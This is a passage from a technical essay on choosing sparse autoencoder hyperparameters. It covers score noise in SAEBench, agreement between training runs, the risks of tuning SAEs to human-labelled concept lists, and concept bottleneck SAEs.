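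If one SAE's score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two SAEs scored once each has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, Chanin uses the t-distribution, which allows for that uncertainty. The smallest difference that counts as reliable at the 95% level is then

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
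|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

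TPP is even less usable with 10 deletions, where the mean was 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.010. The smallest reliable difference would be about 0.04, which is larger than the mean.

SAEBench added the suite of 113 datasets after its original publication. Chanin attributes the suite's reliability to the number of datasets and to cross-validation, which sets each probe's regularisation strength by testing the probe on data left out of its training. If the noise in each dataset is independent, averaging over 113 datasets instead of 5 should cut the noise in the average score by a factor of nearly five. The noise actually fell about ninefold with one latent, but much less with five latents.

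Suppose an SAE with 4,096 latents scores 0.722 on one-latent probing and one with 8,192 latents scores 0.745, a gap of 0.023. On the five-dataset suite, the gap is below the threshold of 0.035, so we can't say which SAE is better. On the larger suite, the gap is almost six times the threshold of 0.004.

Running the evaluation three times per SAE lowers the five-dataset threshold to about 0.020 under Chanin's formula, just low enough for the gap to count. (The paper's text gives a smaller threshold for three runs, 1.6 standard deviations, but its formula gives 2.3.) The thresholds also vary between SAEs. For another SAE on the same layer of Gemma, with about 16,000 latents, the standard deviation was 0.004 instead of 0.009. The threshold would then be 0.016, and a single run of each SAE would have been enough. Measuring the noise on one's own SAEs is therefore safer than copying the 0.035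 threshold.

### Training the same setting three times

None of these thresholds accounts for variation between training runs. The SAE with 8,192 latents might have scored higher because of a favourable random initialization, and rescoring the same trained SAE would not show whether it did.

Chanin measured this variation with four Matryoshka SAE variants that differed only in how many nested block sizes each training step used. He trained each variant from three random starts and scored it at several points during training. He then split the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between random starts, and changes during a run. With the five-dataset suite and one latent, the variants accounted for 5% of the variation and the random starts for 71%. With the 113-dataset suite, the figures were 27% and 8%.

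Only seven of the 34 scores clearly separated the variants, which Chanin defined as differences between variants explaining more than 20% of the variation in a score. Pure noise would pass this test less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven need no labels: three measures of reconstruction and the share of latents that still fire. The other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset suite with one latent and with five. The best variant depended on the score. The variant with one block size did best on the four label-free measures in all three sets of runs, whereas the variant with two did best on the 113-dataset suite with five latents.

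The worked example depends on how much scores on the larger suite vary between training runs. Choi and colleagues ran its 113 tasks on seven methods, with three random starts each, for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The standard deviation between starts always rounded to 0.00, so it was below 0.005. They measured the area under the ROC curve, so the figure may not carry over exactly to accuracy. But even with a standard deviation of 0.005, two single runs would need to differ by only about 0.014 to stand out from this variation, so the gap of 0.023 would probably survive retraining.

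### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, at K = 50 and K = 100, and scored them repeatedly during training. Scores on both probing suites and RAVEL improved steadily. But TPP scores fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more latents deleted, and SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 deleted.

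A score that falls during training may still be right, because training lowers the reconstruction error, and a lower error can come from latents that mix features or fail to fire. Both values of K were also below the L0 of about 200 that suited Gemma in *Sparse but Wrong*, so these SAEs may have become more mixed in some respects. The case against SCR and TPP is stronger because their scores also don't match the known features in the artificial model, where a fall in quality can't explain the results.

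Chanin concludes that SAEBench is "not yet discerning enough to clearly guide most SAE hyperparameter decisions". The evidence supports this for small changes, like the number of block sizes. It is weaker for the choices that matter most here, dictionary size and K, because doubling either may change an SAE much more. The 113-dataset suite separated the four SAEs in the longer training runs well, and those differed in K as well as design. The average rank correlation between the various scores was a moderate 0.44 across these four SAEs, but only 0.08 across the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. A researcher can therefore use the better scores to rule out a poor region of the grid, but should be much more cautious about choosing between neighbouring settings.

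### The best of eighteen

When we compare many settings, noise has probably raised the highest score. Suppose we try six dictionary sizes at three values of K each, and all 18 settings are equally good. If the noise in their scores is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will be on average 1.82 standard deviations above the true value. The top-scoring setting will therefore look about 0.018 better than it is.

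Noise alone will produce an average gap of about 0.036 between the best and worst of the 18 settings. A gap of 0.028 would be reliable at the 95% level for two settings chosen in advance, but applying that threshold to the best and worst settings after seeing the scores would usually find a difference that doesn't exist. To keep the 95% level across all 18 settings, the threshold has to rise to about 0.05.

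If the settings really are equal, choosing any of them does no harm, and the only mistakes would be reporting the inflated top score or reading a trend into the grid. Noise does more harm when one setting is slightly better. If one of the 18 settings is truly better by 0.01 and the other 17 are equal, the better one scores highest only about a quarter of the time. Averaging three independent runs per setting raises this to about half.

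The researcher can remove the bias from the reported score by measuring the winning setting again, but the new measurement has to repeat whichever step caused the noise. A new evaluation seed is enough if the noise comes only from evaluation. If much of it comes from training, as with one-latent probing on the five-dataset suite, the researcher has to retrain the winning setting from new random starts and report those scores. To save compute, they could run the whole grid once, then retrain the best three or four settings several times and choose among them using only the new runs.

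### Agreement between training runs

Retraining also lets researchers check an SAE without labels. If two runs with the same settings learn very different latents, at least one has probably missed much of what the network represents. To measure agreement, researchers pair the latents of the two runs one to one and average either the similarity of their directions or the correlation of their activations.

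In an October 2026 paper, Choi and colleagues used artificial data to test whether agreement between runs indicates accuracy. They compared methods in 16 settings, varying the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were. Agreement correlated with recovery of the true features at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Recovery ranged from near-perfect to almost none, so these correlations don't show that agreement can separate two similar settings. Choi and colleagues also caution that agreement alone does not prove that an SAE has found the true features.

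They then applied the measure to CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, all with 768-dimensional activations. For each network they trained dictionaries at expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16 and L0 values of about 32, 64 and 128, with three random starts per combination. Unlike the image studies in the previous section, they varied size and sparsity together, but they used the grid to compare methods, not to choose a setting.

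The paper's own method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a separate search on each input for the activations that best reconstruct it. Averaged over the grid, its agreement was 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for activations, compared with about 0.71 and 0.57 for the six existing designs. At factor 16, ConSDL took about eleven times as long to train as a ReLU SAE. Its greater consistency didn't reliably improve probing scores, so more reproducible latents are not necessarily better at isolating labelled concepts. With one latent on the 113 language tasks, ConSDL scored 0.73 on Pythia and 0.74 on GPT-2, while BatchTopK scored 0.73 and 0.75.

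Researchers could also use the grid to compare dictionary sizes. Choi and colleagues counted the latents whose directions had an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in the other two runs. For most existing designs, this count grew slowly or levelled off as the dictionary grew, especially on images. At factor 16 on CLIP, a ReLU SAE had about 4,000 such latents out of 12,288. If doubling a dictionary adds thousands of latents but hardly any reproducible ones, a researcher has little reason to trust the additions, even if a matching score rises.

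Duplicate latents can inflate agreement. In one version of ConSDL on CLIP, without the penalty on similar latents, direction agreement was 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. The full method had an agreement of 0.78 and only one duplicate. Choosing by agreement alone would have favoured the version without the penalty, where almost half the latents were redundant, so the count of reproducible latents should exclude duplicates.

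Agreement scores also need a baseline, and *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses the score for random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of that baseline. Low agreement may therefore mean that training was too short, not that the dictionary is too large.

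Finally, runs can agree on the wrong latents. In the red-square example, every run that reaches the minimum loss will learn "red square" rather than "red". An L0 that is too low can also push every run towards the same mixtures. Agreement would be high in such cases, but labels for single colours and shapes could reveal the problem.

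## Risks of tuning to human-defined concepts

A score based on labelled concepts measures only those concepts, even if it has no noise. Premise 5 of the argument for choosing by labels is that settings that recover the labelled concepts well also recover unlabelled ones well. If that is false, a more precise score only makes researchers choose the wrong setting more consistently.

Suppose a network represents 10,000 features, 200 of them are on a labelled list, and two SAE settings recover the following numbers.

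| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed concepts | 180 (90%) | 160 (80%) |
| Unlisted features | 2,940 (30%) | 5,880 (60%) |
| All features | 3,120 | 6,040 |

A researcher who uses the labels to choose picks A. They gain 20 concepts they already had labels for, and lose 2,940 features they had no other way of finding.

Premise 5 requires only that the settings rank in roughly the same order by recovery of listed concepts as by recovery of unlisted ones, even if the shares recovered differ. Whether the orders match probably depends on how the settings affect the latents. Some changes improve or damage nearly all latents at once. In the toy model with 50 features, for example, every latent was a mixture when L0 was far too low, so labels for any ten of the features would probably have revealed the problem. Other changes shift latents from one kind of concept to another, such as from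 rare concepts to the common ones that fill most lists. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for choosing L0 than for choosing dictionary size.

### Hiding some of the concepts

A direct test would be to choose settings using some labelled concepts and score them on others. We have found no such experiment on SAEs, but a few results are relevant. The most encouraging is still from the disentanglement study, where ranking models using labels for two factors gave much the same order as using labels for all the factors, though its datasets had only a handful of factors.

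Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on nine of the ten Imagenette classes, leaving out the fish "tench", and found that combinations of the latents could still partly detect tench. So an SAE can learn components of a concept that was absent from its training data. But because they withheld tench from training and not from the choice of settings, the result doesn't show whether scores on the other nine classes would have predicted the score on tench.

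Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, compared five lists of phrases on a single SAE with 65,536 latents, which used activations from CLIP's image network. For each list, they used a tool called CLIP-Dissect to give each latent the best-fitting phrase, then counted how many of the list's phrases the tool assigned.

| List | Phrases | Share found |
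|---|---|---|
| Broden, a set of visual concepts | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| ImageNet concepts from the VLG-CBM study | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| ImageNet concepts from the DECIDER study | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

Judged by the Broden list alone, this SAE would seem almost complete. Part of the drop in score comes from the lists themselves, since many common words don't describe anything visible and near-synonyms compete for the same latents. The comparison shows that a score on one list is a poor estimate of how much an SAE has found overall. Kulkarni and colleagues give these figures for only one SAE, so they don't show whether the lists would rank several SAEs differently.

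The missing test would not be hard to run for someone who already has a grid of trained SAEs:

1. Sort the labelled concepts into families, so that "red wings" and "red back" are in the same family.
2. Use half of the families to choose a setting.
3. Score every setting on the other half, using new inputs.
4. Repeat with many different splits.

If $H(s)$ is the score of setting $s$ on the held-out concepts and $\hat{s}$ is the setting chosen with the others, the cost of the choice is

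$$\max_s H(s) - H(\hat{s}).$$

In the example above, if the unlisted features were the held-out ones, choosing A would be 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 worse than choosing B. Picking between A and B at random would be only 0.15 worse on average, so using the labels would have led to a worse choice than picking at random. A researcher should therefore compare the shortfall from using labels with the shortfall from a random choice and from a choice made without labels.

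Splitting by family matters because closely related concepts would otherwise appear on both sides, and the test would be too easy. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a suitable grouping. It sorts the 113 language tasks used in SAEBench's larger probing suite into 60 families, and resamples whole families to estimate the uncertainty in a comparison of two SAEs for Pythia-160M. With five latents per task, the new training method scored 0.0039 lower than the usual one, with a 95% interval from 0.0012 to 0.0069. Using only 30 of the families would widen this interval by a factor of about 1.4, to roughly 0.004 on either side, so the held-out half could still separate settings that differ by a hundredth. (The interval doesn't include variation between training runs.)

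Splitting the concept families at random tests whether the chosen hyperparameters also work for similar concepts, which is the easy case. Choosing them on common concepts and evaluating them on rare ones, or choosing on colours and evaluating on shapes, tests premise 5 more directly.

Held-out concepts include only those that somebody thought to label. Synthetic data avoids this limit. In SynthSAEBench's artificial model, a researcher could choose settings using 200 of the 16,384 features and then measure how well each SAE recovers the rest. They could take the 200 from the most common features, from a few of the hierarchical trees, or at random, and see which kind of list leads to the worst choices. Whether the result applies to a real network would depend on how closely the artificial features resemble the network's own, so the test is worth running on both labelled concepts and synthetic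 data.

### Labels that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose a concept list contains "dog", but the network represents five equally common breeds separately. A small SAE with one latent for all dogs scores an F1 of 1. A larger SAE with one latent per breed scores 0.33 with its best latent and 0.75 with a group of three. The larger SAE scores lower because it describes the network in more detail. Labels can also be too specific. If the list contains "spaniel" and the network represents only dogs in general, the "dog" latent scores 0.33, and no hyperparameter setting can improve on that except by chance.

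SAE latents sometimes represent concepts that differ from the human labels. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench, using 168,964 tokens labelled by their first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching the letter. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and latents in general fired disproportionately on tokens with the letter in second position. Zhang and colleagues describe what the SAEs learned as roughly "the letter near the start".

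Their results also raise doubts about how to count absorption. In one TopK SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens beginning with that letter, and a latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them. The "st" latent also fired on "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s", so it doesn't fit the usual account of absorption, in which a latent for a special case of initial "s" fires in place of the general one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the SAE's own concepts. We can't tell from the labels whether Gemma represents letters this way or whether the SAEs have blurred a sharper feature. If Gemma does represent them this way, tuning an SAE to reduce these misses would make it a worse description of the model.

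The best remedy is to label concepts at several levels. With labels for both "dog" and the five breeds, the larger SAE scores lower than the smaller one on "dog" but scores 1 on each breed, so the researcher can see that it has split the concept into categories people recognise. This only works for distinctions that somebody has labelled. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and granularity of the annotations limit their matching score, and that poor annotations also make the perturbation test unreliable because it uses the same matched latents.

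### Labels that go with something else

In one of Klotz and colleagues' SAEs, the latent that best matched "sports ball" apparently represented something closer to "tennis". Such a mismatch can change which SAE scores highest. Suppose 100 photographs contain a ball, 80 of them show tennis, and another five tennis scenes have no visible ball. A latent that fires on all 85 tennis scenes has an F1 of 0.86 for "sports ball". A latent in another SAE that fires only on balls, in any sport, but misses 30% of them has an F1 of 0.82. A researcher selecting by F1 would therefore choose the first SAE, even though it has no latent for balls.

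The perturbation test, which edits the ball out of the photographs, would show that the tennis latent responds to tennis rather than to balls. An easier check is to score the latents on photographs that contain a ball or a tennis scene, but not both. On the 20 photographs of balls from other sports and the five tennis scenes without a ball, the tennis latent scores 0, while the ball latent still scores about 0.82 if it misses balls equally often in every sport. Editing requires a reliable image generator, and choosing the right photographs requires already suspecting that the latent responds to tennis.

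The people who write and apply the labels can introduce similar errors. Suppose annotators label a photograph as a wedding only when they see a white dress, and so miss 20 out of 100 weddings. A latent that fires on all 100 gets an F1 of 0.89, because the 20 unlabelled weddings count as false positives, while a latent that fires only on the 80 with white dresses gets 1. Tuning on these labels would favour the SAE whose latent misses weddings without white dresses.

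Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a CBM is only agreement with one particular reference. The task a concept list was made for also limits what it covers. For example, attributes chosen to tell bird species apart will cover beaks in detail but include little about branches.

Researchers can test how much the choice of concept list matters by using several lists, made by different people for different purposes, and checking whether the same setting scores best on each. If it does, the bias of any one list matters less; otherwise, the "best" dictionary size depends on who wrote the list. It is unclear how often the lists disagree, because studies of dictionary size and sparsity also differ in their networks and scores.

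### Using the same labels twice

If a researcher chooses a setting using a list of labelled concepts, the same list can't provide independent evidence that the setting is good. Noise inflates the best of many scores, and the chosen SAE may also match that list better than it matches other concepts. A high matching score on the list therefore shows that the search succeeded, but not that the SAE is interpretable in general.

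Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) avoided this by choosing a TopK SAE hyperparameter without labels. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, they added a penalty on the activations that TopK is about to discard, to make each latent respond more selectively. For each combination of network, dataset and K, they chose the penalty strength that gave the highest MonoSemanticity score on validation images, provided that reconstruction was no worse than without the penalty. Neither this score, which measures how similar a latent's activating images are, nor the reconstruction error uses labels.

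They then checked the result with ImageNet's class labels. For each latent, they found the class it fired on most often and computed the share of its firings on that class. This "class purity" rose for every network and every K. The table shows averages over three random starts for SAEs with 8,192 latents.

| Network | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.220 → 0.278 | 0.150 → 0.207 | 0.103 → 0.124 |
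| SigLIP2 | 0.285 → 0.310 | 0.240 → 0.267 | 0.188 → 0.213 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.244 → 0.384 | 0.127 → 0.174 | 0.065 → 0.079 |

The gains are much larger than the variation between starts, which had standard deviations of at most 0.004. Jacquier and colleagues chose the penalty without looking at purity, so the gains are better evidence than if the same labels had guided the choice.

Purity is not a fully independent test of the chosen penalty. It was computed on the same validation images used to choose the penalty, and the similarity of images was measured in the activation space of the network being studied. One of the three networks had learned from labelled images, so its activations already group images partly by label. Choosing a penalty for similar images therefore partly means choosing it for images with the same label. The largest gain, from 0.244 to 0.384, was on that network.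 This objection is weaker for CLIP, which learned from captions.

Choosing without labels is also risky, because a criterion that doesn't depend on them can still be a bad guide. In Klotz and colleagues' check, the MonoSemanticity score barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Jacquier and colleagues' condition on reconstruction protects against that failure. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which uses SAEs to build concept bottleneck models for images, relies on reconstruction alone. It tries five learning rates and five L1 penalty strengths, and keeps the combination with the lowest reconstruction error on validation data. This is a reasonable way to choose the learning rate, but it tends to favour the weakest penalty, regardless of the effect on the concepts.

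Class purity would also have been a poor basis for choosing K. A latent for stripes that fires equally on zebras, tigers and two other striped classes has a purity of 0.25, although it may represent stripes perfectly. Purity in the table falls steadily as K rises, so someone using it to choose K would pick 32 and might lose latents for properties that many classes share.

Researchers who use labels to choose hyperparameters can hold some back for the final check. They need to hold out concepts as well as images, because new images can show whether a latent matched a concept by luck, but not whether the chosen hyperparameters work for concepts outside the dictionary. Held-out examples can also be too similar to the ones used for tuning. Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule to describe which tokens activated Gemma's "b" latent. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens from the same task, but its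 F1 was only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

### Rejecting bad settings instead of ranking good ones

Rocchi and colleagues defend labels more modestly, calling a CBM a "partial sanity check" that shows whether an expected structure is present without restricting what else the SAE finds. They argue that if none of an SAE's latents relates to concepts people recognise, there is reason to question the whole decomposition. They also point out that people who study vision networks already rely on human judgement to interpret latents. A fixed list at least makes that judgement the same for every SAE.

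The strongest form of this defence replaces premise 5 with the weaker premise that if a setting fails badly on listed concepts that a probe shows the network represents, it will also fail on most unlisted concepts. The researcher uses the labels only to discard such settings, and chooses among the rest on other grounds, such as agreement between training runs or reconstruction of new inputs. In the example at the start of this section, A and B recover 90% and 80% of the list, so both pass, and the labels give the researcher no further reason to prefer A.

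The weaker premise, that an SAE that does very badly on listed concepts will also do badly on unlisted ones, is much easier to believe. Very little training, or an L0 that is far too low, harms the recovery of both. The main exception is a large SAE that has split the listed concepts into parts while learning many rarer ones. It could fail a test that allows only one latent per concept and still be the best SAE for discovery. Before rejecting it, the researcher should check whether small groups of latents, or finer-grained labels, recover the concepts it seems to have lost.

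They also have to decide what counts as failing. A workable rule is to reject any setting that doesn't clearly beat its untrained baseline, or that falls behind the best setting by a large margin fixed in advance. Requiring an SAE to come close to a probe would be too strict, since even the best SAEs for the chess model fell far short of that.

This defence doesn't fully support Rocchi and colleagues' recommendation of a "sweet spot". A partial check could show that an expansion factor of 2 is acceptable, but not that it is better than 4 or 8 when all three pass, so the recommendation still depends on premise 5.

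### Why not train a probe?

Another objection is that anyone who has labels doesn't need an SAE. Two large comparisons from 2025 support it. One of them, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. According to the summary in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a classifier trained on SAE latents did no better than one trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. This was true even when the labels were few, noisy or unbalanced, conditions in which a sparse list of meaningful latents might have been expected to help.

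The other comparison is AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, which used 500 concepts and the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, including a linear probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat the SAE at steering, which means making the model bring a given concept into its answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in response to this line of research.

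Peng and colleagues find these results unsurprising. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack. Developers also train language models to follow instructions, so prompting is a strong baseline for steering.

Peng and colleagues cite later, more positive results for SAEs on known concepts, especially when cost is taken into account: Arad and colleagues on steering, Cywiński and Deja on removing concepts from image generators, and Nguyen and colleagues on efficiency. Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs steer well if one selects the right latents. Results from Kulkarni and colleagues suggest why the selection matters. In the SAE they studied, 39% of latents were above average at matching a phrase and 44% at steering a model towards that phrase. Both were true of 19% of latents, close to the 17% expected if the two properties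 were unrelated. So how well latents match a label is not a good basis for choosing which ones to steer with, and presumably not for choosing a whole dictionary either.

Peng and colleagues mainly answer that SAEs have a different purpose. SAEs compare unfavourably with other methods when the researcher names the concept at the start, and favourably when the aim is to discover the concept. For example, Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. A probe can't do this, because someone has to specify the concept it detects.

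If Peng and colleagues are right, premise 5 matters even more, because researchers would be tuning SAEs on known concepts in order to use them on unknown ones. But their paper also makes the premise somewhat more plausible. They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher doesn't know that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise. Labelled lists may therefore resemble the concepts that SAEs discover more than the word "unknown" suggests. However, other latents in the paper's examples represent familiar concepts that are unlikely to be on anyone's list, such as people named Katie or Kathryn in speeches to Congress.

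Their account also suggests that matching scores reward the wrong latents when the goal is discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and ignore the latent, so missed cases matter little. Suppose a latent fires on only 30% of headlines about protests but on nothing else. Its F1 is 0.46, yet a person could name it at once. A latent that is too broad does more harm. In a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets, researchers at Anthropic found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A latent for animals in general could not have shown this, although it would match the label "animal" better. Someone tuning an SAE for discovery should therefore give precision far more weight than recall, even in the final score.

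Researchers can also use probes and SAEs together. A researcher with labels for 312 bird attributes can train probes to detect those attributes, use the same labels to reject bad SAE settings, and use the SAE to look for concepts the labels don't cover.

### Building the listed concepts in

Kulkarni and colleagues presented the concept bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE) at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR. It keeps part of an ordinary SAE and adds a latent for each concept that the user wants but the SAE lacks. In principle, this removes the pressure to tune the SAE on the user's list of concepts, because the added latents represent the missing ones.

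They start with a trained Matryoshka SAE and give each latent two scores. The interpretability score is how well the latent matches its phrase from CLIP-Dissect. For the steerability score, they set the latent to a high value, pass the result to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and compare its one-word description with the phrase. They keep the 30,000 latents with the highest sum of the two scores, delete the other 35,536, and freeze what remains. The new part then computes

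$$c = E(x - b), \qquad \hat{x} = W'_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b + D\,\text{TopK}(c),$$

where $z'$ holds the activations of the remaining latents, $W'_{\text{dec}}$ their directions, and $b$ the SAE's original offset. Each entry of $c$ is the score for one added concept, and only the five highest contribute to the reconstruction.

Three objectives train the new encoder $E$ and decoder $D$. The first reduces the usual reconstruction error, which deleting latents had made worse. The second makes the concept scores agree with labels from a small CLIP model, which rates how well each phrase fits the image, so nobody has to annotate anything. The third feeds the reconstruction back through $E$ and adjusts $D$ until the same concepts come out, so that changing a concept's score should change the result in the intended way.

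Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains over the original SAE of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across two versions of LLaVA and an image generator. For one version of LLaVA, they also break down where the gains came from.

| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, all latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Remaining latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
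| Added concept latents | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| CB-SAE, all latents | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Almost all of the improvement came from deleting latents with low scores, which alone raised average interpretability from 0.154 to 0.238. Adding new latents raised it only to 0.244 and slightly lowered average steerability. The new latents also supply the missing concepts and improve reconstruction, but these averages don't measure either benefit.

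Kulkarni and colleagues also used the same kind of score twice, first to choose which latents to delete and then to report the averages. On the MonoSemanticity score, which they did not use for deletion, the same model improved much less, from 0.517 to 0.556. The high interpretability of the added latents calls for similar caution, because one CLIP model supplied their training labels and a larger one evaluated them. Any mistakes the two models share would count as successes.

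Deleting latents is the most worrying step for discovering new concepts. A latent gets a low interpretability score when no phrase on the list describes it well, so a latent for a concept nobody had thought of would score low too. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the latents that scored below average on both measures as largely inactive, but there were only 23,763 of those, so at least 11,773 of the deleted latents were above average on one measure or the other. A user who wants to find new concepts could keep all the original latents and add the missing concepts, but the model would be larger and its average score lower.
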